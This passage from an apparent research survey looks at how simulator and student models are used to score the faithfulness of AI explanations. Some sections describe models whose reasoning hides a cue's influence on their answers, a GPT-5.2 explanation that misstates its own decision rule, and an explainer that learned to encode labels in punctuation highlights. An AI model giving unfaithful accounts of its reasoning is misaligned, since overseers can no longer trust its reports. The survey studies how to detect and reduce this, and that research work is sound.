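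Another loophole is that a teacher could, in principle, "explain" itself by handing over all of its weights, which a student built the same way could copy exactly. Pruthi and colleagues closed this loophole by allowing only explanations that people can read and by using students built differently from the teacher.

They conclude that trivial explanations never beat training without explanations, but the BiLSTM's results do not support this. With 4,000 reviews, trivial highlights raised its agreement by 6.3 points and random ones by 4.7, although the paper does not mark either gain as statistically significant. These highlights contain no useful information about the teacher's reasons, so the extra training task may itself have helped a weak student. Random highlights are therefore a fairer baseline than no highlights. Attention-based highlights raised the BiLSTM's agreement by 7.0 points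 over training without highlights, but by only 2.3 points over random highlights. For the BERT-base student, the gain was 2.4 points over training without highlights and 3.3 points over random highlights.

### Whether the ranking depends on the student

If a different student would have led to a different ranking of the explanations, the score reflects the student as much as the explanations. Pruthi and colleagues answered this objection with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

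| What differed between the two rankings | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Learning method, same student | 0.64 |
| Student, both using attention regularisation | 0.65 |
| Student, both using multi-task learning | 0.47 |
| Any combination of student and method | 0.52 |

A τ of 0.52 means two rankings agree on the order of about three in four pairs. Much of that agreement is at the top of the list, where attention-based explanations usually came first. Lower down, a method's rank could change a lot. DeepLIFT, which compares each word's effect with that of a blank input, tied for last among ten conditions when a BERT-base student used multi-task learning, but came second with a BERT-large student. Pruthi and colleagues also report a τ of 0.95 between BiLSTM students trained with different settings, although the ranks they print agree less closely.

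They advise averaging scores over several kinds of student and checking the result with the people who will use the explanations. Results from a single student can support the claim that one method clearly beats another, but they are weak evidence for ranking methods that score within a point of each other.

### Whether the student stands in for a person

Pruthi and colleagues tried the check with people. They showed 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews each, with the model's predictions and highlighted words, then asked them to guess the model's predictions for 20 new reviews without highlights. Since the model was right 93.5% of the time, a worker could have done well just by judging the reviews. The researchers therefore chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them.

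Workers who had seen random highlights guessed 75% of the predictions correctly, compared with 69% for attention-based highlights and 68% for LIME. None of these differences was statistically significant. With ten people per group, the study could have detected only a large effect, so it neither confirms nor refutes the students' ranking.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, cite this mismatch as evidence that Pruthi's students are not proxies for people. They point out that the students' training was never meant to reproduce the experience of a study participant. Training makes thousands of small adjustments to a student's weights, under a loss that forces its attention onto the highlighted words, while a crowdworker reads 40 reviews and may ignore the highlights.

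Chen and colleagues instead give a trained model exactly the information that a human participant would see, including the explanation at test time. In one task, trained models and people had to predict whether another model's output would rise if one of its inputs increased. With LIME explanations, the trained models answered 99.7% of the questions correctly and people 69.4%. With explanations from a rival method, SHAP, the figures were 64.9% and 41.4%. The trained models' scores correctly indicated that LIME helped people more, but greatly overstated how well people would do with it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using such models to decide which explanations to test on people, not to replace the test.

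### Training the explainer on the student's imitation

Pruthi and colleagues suggested that an explainer could learn from its students' results. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), by Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, including Pruthi, put this idea into practice. Its method resembles training a teacher on how much its student improves, except that the student learns to match the teacher's output, right or wrong. The student's weights also change during the process, whereas Cetin and colleagues kept their student's weights fixed.

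The model under explanation does not change either, since the purpose is to explain its existing behaviour. Only a separate explainer learns. Write φ for the explainer's parameters, θ for the student's weights and T for the model. The method contains one optimisation problem inside another. The inner one trains the student, much as attention regularisation does:

θ(φ) = the θ that minimises the average of [ imitation loss(S_θ(x), T(x)) + β · mismatch(student's highlights, explainer's highlights) ].

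The outer one adjusts the explainer so that the student it produces will imitate the model well on other inputs, without explanations:

choose φ to minimise the average of imitation loss(S_θ(φ)(x), T(x)).

Solving this exactly would require training a new student for every small change to the explainer. Fernandes and colleagues instead train the two together. In each cycle, the student takes one training step. The method then calculates a further trial step, works out how changing the explainer would have improved the student's imitation of the teacher after that step, adjusts the explainer accordingly, and discards the trial step.

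The explainer is very simple. A model like BERT has many sets of attention weights, called heads, and the explainer learns how much each head should count when it combines them into a single set of highlights. The model for film reviews had 48 heads, so the explainer had only 48 numbers to learn, and most of them ended up at zero. With so few numbers, it has little room to develop a code that signals the label. Two members of the team had earlier trained an explainer whose student did see the explanations at test time, and that explainer sometimes learned to signal the label by highlighting only punctuation or common words.

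The team tested the method on film reviews, on photographs in 100 categories, and on predicting how people would rate machine translations. The table compares students given no explanations, students given explanations that weighted all attention heads equally, and students taught by the trained explainer. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| Task and measure | Training examples | No explanations | All heads equal | Trained explainer |
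|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, agreement (%) | 500 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 91.5 |
| Film reviews, agreement (%) | 2,000 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Photographs, agreement (%) | 2,250 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Photographs, agreement (%) | 9,000 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Translation ratings, correlation | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Translation ratings, correlation | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.847 | 0.856 |

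The effect was large on film reviews, where a student with 500 examples explained by the trained explainer did better than one with 2,000 examples and no explanations. On the other two tasks, equal weights already gave most of the benefit. In translation with 8,400 examples, highlights based on the size of the model's gradients even did slightly better, at 0.864.

The translation results also show that this score depends little on how good the teacher is. The model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.63 with people's, but its students' ratings had a correlation of up to 0.86 with the model's.

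With 1,000 film reviews, integrated gradients, one of the untrained methods, raised agreement by 1.1 points in the earlier study by Pruthi and colleagues but lowered it by 1.7 points in the study by Fernandes and colleagues. Fernandes and colleagues think the results may differ because they used the scores of all the words, while the earlier study kept only the top tenth. The two studies also used different models. If such a small choice can decide whether a method helps, a poor score may reflect how the researchers prepared the highlights for the student.

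The trained explainer's highlights also looked more like human ones. On film reviews, it scored a word people had highlighted above one they had not about 73% of the time, compared with 68% with equal weights and 75% for the best single head, chosen using human highlights. For photographs, three volunteers who knew the researchers ranked its explanations first. Neither test measured whether people could predict the model better, and Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by simulation alone.

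### Comparing different kinds of explanation

Pruthi and colleagues compared only explanations of the same form. They noted that a fair comparison across forms would have to give each student about the same amount of information. Hong and Roth have since trained students on explanations that language models wrote in words. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), compares highlighting of single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. The tasks had inputs in two parts, such as a claim and the evidence for it, and each pair connects the two parts. For example, one pair links "the most populous county in the USA" in one part to "Los Angeles County" in the other.

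Sun gave every student the same number of highlighted words, whichever kind of explanation it received. The models were BERT and BART, another small model of the same generation. In 10 of 12 comparisons, pairs of phrases helped students most in predicting the original model's outputs. In one comparison, the pairs raised a BERT student's F1 score from 84.7 to 88.9, while single words raised it to 86.0. The pairs may have done better because a phrase supplies context that scattered words lack.

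These gains are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Sun left the highlights in the input at test time. Sun justifies this by arguing that highlights, unlike explanations in words, add no information to the text, but trivial highlights reveal the label by their position alone. Real methods are not designed to encode the answer, but they calculate their highlights from the model's prediction, so the highlights could reveal part of that prediction. This part of the thesis also doesn't include a test with random highlights, which would show how much a student gains from having any words marked.

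Sun also cites Pruthi and colleagues for the claim that automated simulation scores correlate strongly with human studies. But in their own study with people, Pruthi and colleagues found no significant differences between explanations, and the group that saw random highlights had the highest average.

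## Scoring explanations by a reader who predicts the teacher's answers

The students in the previous section had to imitate a teacher without seeing explanations at test time. Most recent studies of simulation gain let the simulator read an explanation while it predicts. The simulator needs no training for this, so researchers can test written explanations from the largest models. But they need another way to stop the explanation from giving away the answer.

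### Keeping the answer out of the score

Hase and colleagues proposed an early solution in 2020, *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS). It builds on their test for leaks, in which a simulator, here a small T5 model, sees the explanation without the question. They calculate the simulation gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give both groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations).

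Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 100 lower it by 10. The ordinary gain is 17 points, but the adjusted score is only 5 because it weights the two groups equally. This weighting can make the score depend heavily on very few explanations. About 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, as estimated with the T5 simulator, so half the score depends on the remaining 3%.

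In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues asked the simulator to predict the model's answer to a counterfactual question instead of the question the model had explained. The simulator already has the original answer, so repeating it in the explanation does not help the prediction. But the counterfactual can be too loosely related to the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites an example from their work in which a model reasons that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The counterfactual asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the simulator needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation does not mention. Chen and colleagues also measured the simulator's accuracy only with explanations, so their scores do not show how much the explanations improved it.

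### Eighteen models explain themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tries to fix both problems. Its questions come from seven datasets, most of them tables of real records. A typical question lists a few facts about an employee, such as her age, salary and years at the company, and asks whether she is likely to leave soon. Others concern heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For most datasets, the counterfactual is another record from the same table that differs in at most two facts, so it is realistic and close to the original. The study used 1,000 pairs of questions per dataset.

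Each of 18 models answered the questions and explained its answers. Five simulators then predicted each model's answer to the counterfactual, once with only its original answer and once with its explanation as well. If A₀ is their average accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

This is the share of the simulators' errors that the explanations removed. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%, which gives 0.1026 / 0.2882, or 35.6%. The table shows this and other results in percent. The last column is the share of cases in which all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

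| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain | All simulators wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

On average, every model's explanations helped the reader predict its answers, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain, at 36.5%.

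The results varied widely between subjects. The normalised gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made the simulators' predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices increased the simulators' errors by 30%.

GPT-5.2 gave a clear example of a misleading explanation. It had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

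The study calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. It doesn't show that the explanation misled the simulators, because they may have been just as wrong without it. Some errors are also unavoidable, since models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Even a simulator that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%.

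### A model's own explanation against an outsider's

A simulator might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. They used the three best models from each of five families. The table shows the normalised gains (%).

| Family of the model being predicted | Own explanations | Outside explanations | Difference (points) |
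|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped simulators predict its answers more than other models' explanations did. This held even for the Gemma models, where most of the other explanations came from stronger models. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. When the counterfactual gave her more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly from that model's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

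*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma models had a small advantage even though they do not reason before they answer, so they could not have been drawing on such reasoning when they explained themselves.

The outside explanations, however, achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the simulators was available from any capable model that had reached the same answer. Part of the benefit came from reducing false predictions of change. When a model's answer stayed the same, simulators wrongly predicted that it would change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one.

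The size of the advantage is also somewhat uncertain. According to the main text, no simulator came from the same family as the model being predicted or the model explaining, but the formula in the appendix excludes only the explainer's family. If the researchers followed the formula, they compared slightly different groups of simulators, which could matter for differences this small.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no sign of privileged knowledge in a different test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of how one of them behaved, then asked both to predict how changes to a prompt would affect that model. Whichever model they studied, it predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. The two results can both be right, because this experiment tested predictions rather than explanations, but it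 gives a reason not to draw strong conclusions from an advantage of 2 to 4 points.

### When the simulator solves the task instead

A simulator can often predict a model's answer by working out the correct one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, examines how much this shortcut distorts the scores. Its simulators predicted the output of text classifiers, which sorted biographies by occupation, film reviews by opinion, and other texts by topic or emotion. In the fullest version, a simulator saw 20 texts with the classifier's labels and explanations of those labels, then predicted the labels of 20 new texts without seeing explanations.

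The classifier had mislabelled half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would agree with it only 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, simulators that were told only the task and the class names agreed with it more than 70% of the time, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of its mistakes. Presumably many of the texts it mislabelled were misleading for the simulators too.

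Explanations added little to this baseline. The study tested highlighted words, written rationales, and "concepts", groups of related words extracted from the classifier's internal workings. With the main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, concepts and highlighted words produced statistically significant but small gains. Two other simulators gave similar results, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern.

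The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference to simulators' scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked the dentist class to words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as a concept that counted against that class. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling them to copy the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

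Researchers had tried to block the shortcut by hiding the names of the classes. The simulator is then given only labels like "Class_0" and has to infer their meaning from the examples and explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests this remedy with an explanation that deliberately describes "Class_0" only with the concept "surgeon". This explanation reveals what the label stands for but nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it scored higher than every real explanation method. Hiding the names in the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, since a synonym or a description could reveal the same thing.

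The study makes several recommendations:

- include many of the model's errors among the test questions, because these are where its behaviour differs from the correct answer;
- compare every method with an explanation that does nothing but leak the label;
- use several simulators, prefer the better ones, and report their results separately;
- repeat the experiment often enough for stable results, and report the size of an effect as well as its significance;
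- choose new or difficult tasks that simulators cannot solve from what they already know.

Its own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. The shortcut was probably less of a problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, since a few facts about an employee don't settle whether she will leave. The simulators in that study also had an explanation available for each prediction. The study's comparison with outside explanations serves the same purpose as the second recommendation, because it shows how much of the gain an explanation can bring even when it doesn't come from the model itself.

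### People as readers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the same kind of task to models and to people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA and explained their answers. The counterfactuals came from three language models that wrote new questions freely and from four types of controlled edits, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

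Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker simulator by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from the simulators being more willing to guess. They could decline to predict, and this apparently counted as an error, since the weaker one scored 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions before it saw explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations written after the answer worked about as well as chains of thought.

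The 28 human participants gained much less. Their accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Even the largest improvement for any type of counterfactual, from 76% to 82% on questions with an added fact, could be due to chance, since each type had 100 predictions.

Participants did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail misled them. One participant first predicted correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous, and got the prediction wrong.

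The simulator's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, which is not far above chance for questions with two possible answers. A gain of 15 or 30 points for a model is therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation would help a person. In this study, explanations mainly increased people's confidence in their predictions and hardly improved their accuracy.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes a model predictable

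If a simulator can score explanations, it can also supply a reward for training. Hase and colleagues had already tried this in 2020 with a penalty for leakage, and it raised their adjusted score in some settings. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to the reasoning of models with up to 235 billion parameters. Their method has five steps:

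1. Create pairs of related questions. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the counterfactual leaves the cue out. In the other, a language model writes a general counterfactual, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most.
2. Have the model reason about both questions and answer them.
3. Have a simulator read the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predict the model's answer to the counterfactual. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning, for comparison.
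4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, have the model rewrite it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to produce the reasoning that worked and avoid the reasoning that failed.

Write r⁺ and y⁺ for reasoning that worked and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ for reasoning that failed and its answer. The loss for a question x is roughly

−R · log P(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − P(r⁻, y⁻ | x)).

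The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with predicting without it. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds.

The reward discourages the model from hiding a cue's influence on its answer, but not from following the cue. In one example, a user said that she had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and that she did not think this was wrong. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b argued that the act was minor and agreed with her. After training, it gave the same answer, but first reasoned that people would usually judge the act unacceptable and stated that it would adjust its response to her view. A simulator could now tell that the model would have answered differently without her remark.

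On cues, the headline improvement is 35 points. This figure refers to the *G-mean*, not to ordinary accuracy:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared).

A simulator that caught a quarter of the influenced answers and raised no false alarms would have a G-mean of 50%. For gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On one of them, the simulator went from catching 12% of the influenced answers to catching 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The G-mean also improved on cues the model had not seen in training. Instructing the model to reason more faithfully helped much less, even when the prompt described the test.

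Rewriting brought the G-mean to 78% in about two hours, while reinforcement learning without it took more than ten. But the model was told to mention the cue's influence when it rewrote its reasoning, so the cue results were easier to achieve than a general ability to explain itself would be.

On general counterfactuals, simulation accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Hase and Potts chose questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed, to make the simulator rely on the reasoning. Even so, simulators that never saw the reasoning also improved on two of the four datasets, so the improvement there came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict. On the other two, the reasoning became more useful, adding 1.5 points to the simulator's accuracy before training and 2.4 and 3.0 points after. A fifth dataset, which mainly tests knowledge, showed no improvement.

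The training also generalised poorly to some other kinds of cue. In one experiment, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against an answer, such as labelling it "INCORRECT". Training on cues did not help with general counterfactuals, or vice versa.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their behaviour in general rules. Llama-3.1-8B described how it handled a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and what it would refuse. Its training rewarded rules that matched its actual responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used the rules to predict whether the model would refuse 400 new requests. Training raised the normalised gain from −9% to 81%, so rules that had slightly misled Gemini became very informative.

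Another approach is to leave the rules unchanged and train the model to follow them. After this training, attacks from a standard set of harmful requests succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%. But the normalised gain was −29%, so the model's descriptions of itself had not improved.

Without further safeguards, models trained this way tended to settle on vague principles such as "be safe", which no behaviour clearly contradicts but which do not help anyone predict what the model will do. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues required the rules to state what the model would and would not produce, and had several judges with different ethical outlooks interpret them. The test requests also have to include some that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with almost everything, so its training did little to favour a precise rule about refusals over a vague one.

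### Weak and strong simulators

The choice of simulator can change the result as much as the explanation does. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the five simulators in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and the share of errors that explanations removed, calculated from those accuracies.

| Simulator | Without explanation | With explanation | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 |
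| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 |

The two simulators that predicted best without explanations gained about 5 points from them, and the others gained 11 or 12. Explanations also removed a smaller share of the first two simulators' errors, so their smaller gains were not only due to having less room to improve. The five simulators still broadly agreed on which models explained themselves best, with a coefficient of agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a simulator may be more reliable for ranking explanations than for measuring how much they help.

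Karvonen and colleagues found a case where the effect changed direction. They studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers from two inputs named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. They collected tens of thousands of such investigations and trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour by naming its causes and the edits that would demonstrate them.

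Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour, both from the conversation alone and with the model's explanation added. Explanations from the untrained models helped none of the simulators, while those from the trained models helped the weakest but made the strongest less accurate.

The trained models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but they were often wrong. The trained Qwen3-8B's explanations of its verdicts on moral questions cited the user's stated opinion as a cause 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when it had not. Such explanations may help a weak simulator by pointing to factors that could matter. A strong simulator can already infer many of these from the conversation, so it gains little from the good suggestions and can still be misled by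 the bad ones.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reached a more positive result because its models explained simple decisions about a few listed facts. Long conversations contain many possible causes, so an explanation may be largely right without covering the edit being tested. A lower score from a strong simulator therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is mostly false.

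Testing explanations on a weak student measures how well they help similar students, but it is a poor test of whether they describe the teacher accurately. Text that would mislead a better-informed reader can still raise the weak student's score, and training a teacher on that score could make such text more common. To test accuracy, researchers need a simulator, a model that predicts the teacher's answers, that already does well without explanations. Otherwise, they could mistake the benefit of learning about the task for the benefit of learning about the teacher. If explanations help only weak simulators, they probably contain little that a stronger one could not work out alone.

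## Where the two scores agree and where they part

A student simulating the teacher can improve by learning about the task or about the teacher. A hypothetical test based on the first section's example shows how each affects the two scores. In that example, the teacher answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and the unaided student's accuracy and agreement with the teacher are both 60%. Suppose the student then receives explanations of either the subject or the teacher's habits, including its regular mistakes.

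| Student | Right on the teacher's 80 correct answers | Right on the teacher's 20 mistakes | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| With explanations of the subject | 78 | 12 | 90 | 86 |
| With explanations of the teacher's habits | 78 | 2 | 80 | 96 |

Both kinds of explanation help equally on the questions the teacher answers correctly. On the 20 questions the teacher gets wrong, the student copies 8 of the mistakes after explanations of the subject and 18 after explanations of the teacher's habits. Explanations of the subject raise the task score more, by 30 points against 20, while explanations of the habits raise the simulation score more, by 36 points against 26.

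### How far apart the scores can be

Accuracy and agreement can differ only because of questions that the teacher gets wrong. Write e for the teacher's error rate, a for the share of all questions on which the teacher is wrong and the student is right, and b for the share on which both give the same wrong answer. Then

accuracy − agreement = a − b.

Since a and b cannot add up to more than e, accuracy and agreement can differ by at most e. In the example, that limit is 20 points, and the two scores differ by 16 for the student that learned the teacher's habits.

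Each gain also subtracts the student's unaided score, so the two gains can differ by up to 2e. By the same reasoning, if one explanation beats another by more than 2e on either score, it also beats it on the other. The example and these limits are original to this report, not published results.

The two scores are therefore almost equal when the teacher is nearly perfect. The Llama model that supplied hints in the study by Dong and colleagues solves 98% of GSM8K problems. Any student's accuracy on those problems is within 2 percentage points of its agreement with that teacher, so a simulation test built on them would measure little more than the student's mathematical ability.

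A test of simulation needs questions that the teacher often gets wrong, or questions without a right answer, such as moral dilemmas. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used both. On questions with known answers, its models were right 57% to 58% of the time when they reported high or medium confidence, and 68% of the time on the few answers they gave with low confidence. Yet explanations of the low-confidence answers raised the simulators' accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 11.9 points for high-confidence answers.

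*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also found that the choice of questions matters. On film reviews, simulators gave the gold label almost every time, whatever explanations they had. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

A student can make many of the same mistakes as its teacher before it reads any explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of these questions, and more accurate models tended to have more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that the teacher gets wrong and the unaided student gets right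 are therefore the best test of whether explanations teach the student its teacher's habits.

The limit on accuracy and agreement applies to a single set of answers. In practice, researchers often tell a student to solve the problems when they measure task gain and to predict the teacher's answers when they measure simulation gain, so the student may answer differently on the two tests. A student that understood both the subject and the teacher perfectly could then score 100% on each, whereas with one set of answers in the example above, accuracy and agreement could total at most 180%.

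### One model's reasoning and another's answers

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, Hong and Roth tested whether explanations reveal something specific to one model. They explained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that their passages don't answer. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to one question and predicted the same model's answer to the other.

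The models wrote some of the explanations themselves, as a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation. Others came from MExGen, a program that alters parts of the passage and measures how much the model's answer changes. These explanations used a fixed template to quote the most important sentence, word, or both. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

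| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| MExGen's evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Chains of thought helped most. They averaged 31 to 36 words, compared with 21 to 26 for post-hoc explanations, so length alone is unlikely to account for the difference. The most important sentence was the second most helpful. For Llama, it helped far more than a random sentence, which added 4.5 points.

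But Llama's gain depended heavily on how the evidence was presented. Naming the most important word as well as quoting the sentence cut the gain almost in half, and rewording the evidence as fluent prose removed most of it. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead, Llama's chains of thought still added 17.9 points, but the most important sentence added only 3.9.

The advantage of chains of thought may not extend to other settings. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations that Qwen models wrote for users helped simulators more than the models' raw reasoning did. The raw reasoning was more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

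Hong and Roth then showed GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and had it predict another model's answers. In the next table, rows show the source of the chain of thought and columns show the model whose answers GPT-5-mini predicted.

| Source of the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
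| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of Mistral and Qwen. This comparison is not quite fair, because most kinds of explanation helped less with predicting Mistral than with predicting Llama and Qwen. Even Mistral's own reasoning helped more with predicting the other two models.

Within each column, where the predicted model stays the same, other models' reasoning produced 87% of the gain for Llama, 92% for Mistral and 94% for Qwen. This is close to the 88% to 95% that outside explanations produced in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Mistral's reasoning cannot reveal habits that only Llama has, so most of the gain must come from something the models share. Hong and Roth conclude that this is mainly information relevant to the task.

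Part of that information may be the text of the passage. According to the paper's main text, the predictor has the passage, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the two questions, the model's answer and the explanation. If GPT-5-mini did not have the passage, it could learn the contents from any explanation that quoted them.

One of the paper's examples supports this suspicion. The question was when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would answer 1890. According to the chain of thought, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. GPT-5-mini would have been unlikely to predict 1890 if it had read the passage. After reading the chain of thought, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

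The models may also make some of the same mistakes, in which case one model's reasoning would help predict another's wrong answers. Hong and Roth could have separated task knowledge from shared mistakes by also scoring the predictions against the gold labels and looking separately at the questions each model got wrong, but they report neither analysis.

In a second experiment, the student did receive the passage. Following the method of Pruthi and colleagues, Hong and Roth trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on a teacher's answers, with or without its explanations. They then tested the student on questions with the passage but no explanation. Training on chains of thought raised the student's agreement with Llama by 15.3 points and with Mistral by 3.3. Post-hoc explanations raised agreement with Mistral slightly more, by 4.3 points.

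Quoting the most important sentence improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama by 16.9 points, but training the student on such sentences lowered its agreement with Llama by 1 point. This fits the suspicion that the sentences helped GPT-5-mini mainly by showing it parts of a passage it could not see.

The student's gain from chains of thought does not show that it learned Llama's habits either. Training on rationales also makes students better at the task, and a student that reads more accurately will agree more often with any teacher that is usually right. Format may explain some of the gain too, since the students trained without explanations still had to write out their reasoning, which they had never practised.

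The evidence supports a modest version of Hong and Roth's conclusion. Any competent model's explanation can provide most of the measured simulation gain, whether that gain comes from facts, skill or shared mistakes. The missing passage cannot explain the similar result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because the simulators in that paper saw all the facts the models had.

### True explanations and faithful ones

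An explanation is true if it is right about the subject and faithful if it is right about how the teacher reached its answer. It can be both, only one or neither. Suppose the question is whether 1/8 is larger than 1/6.

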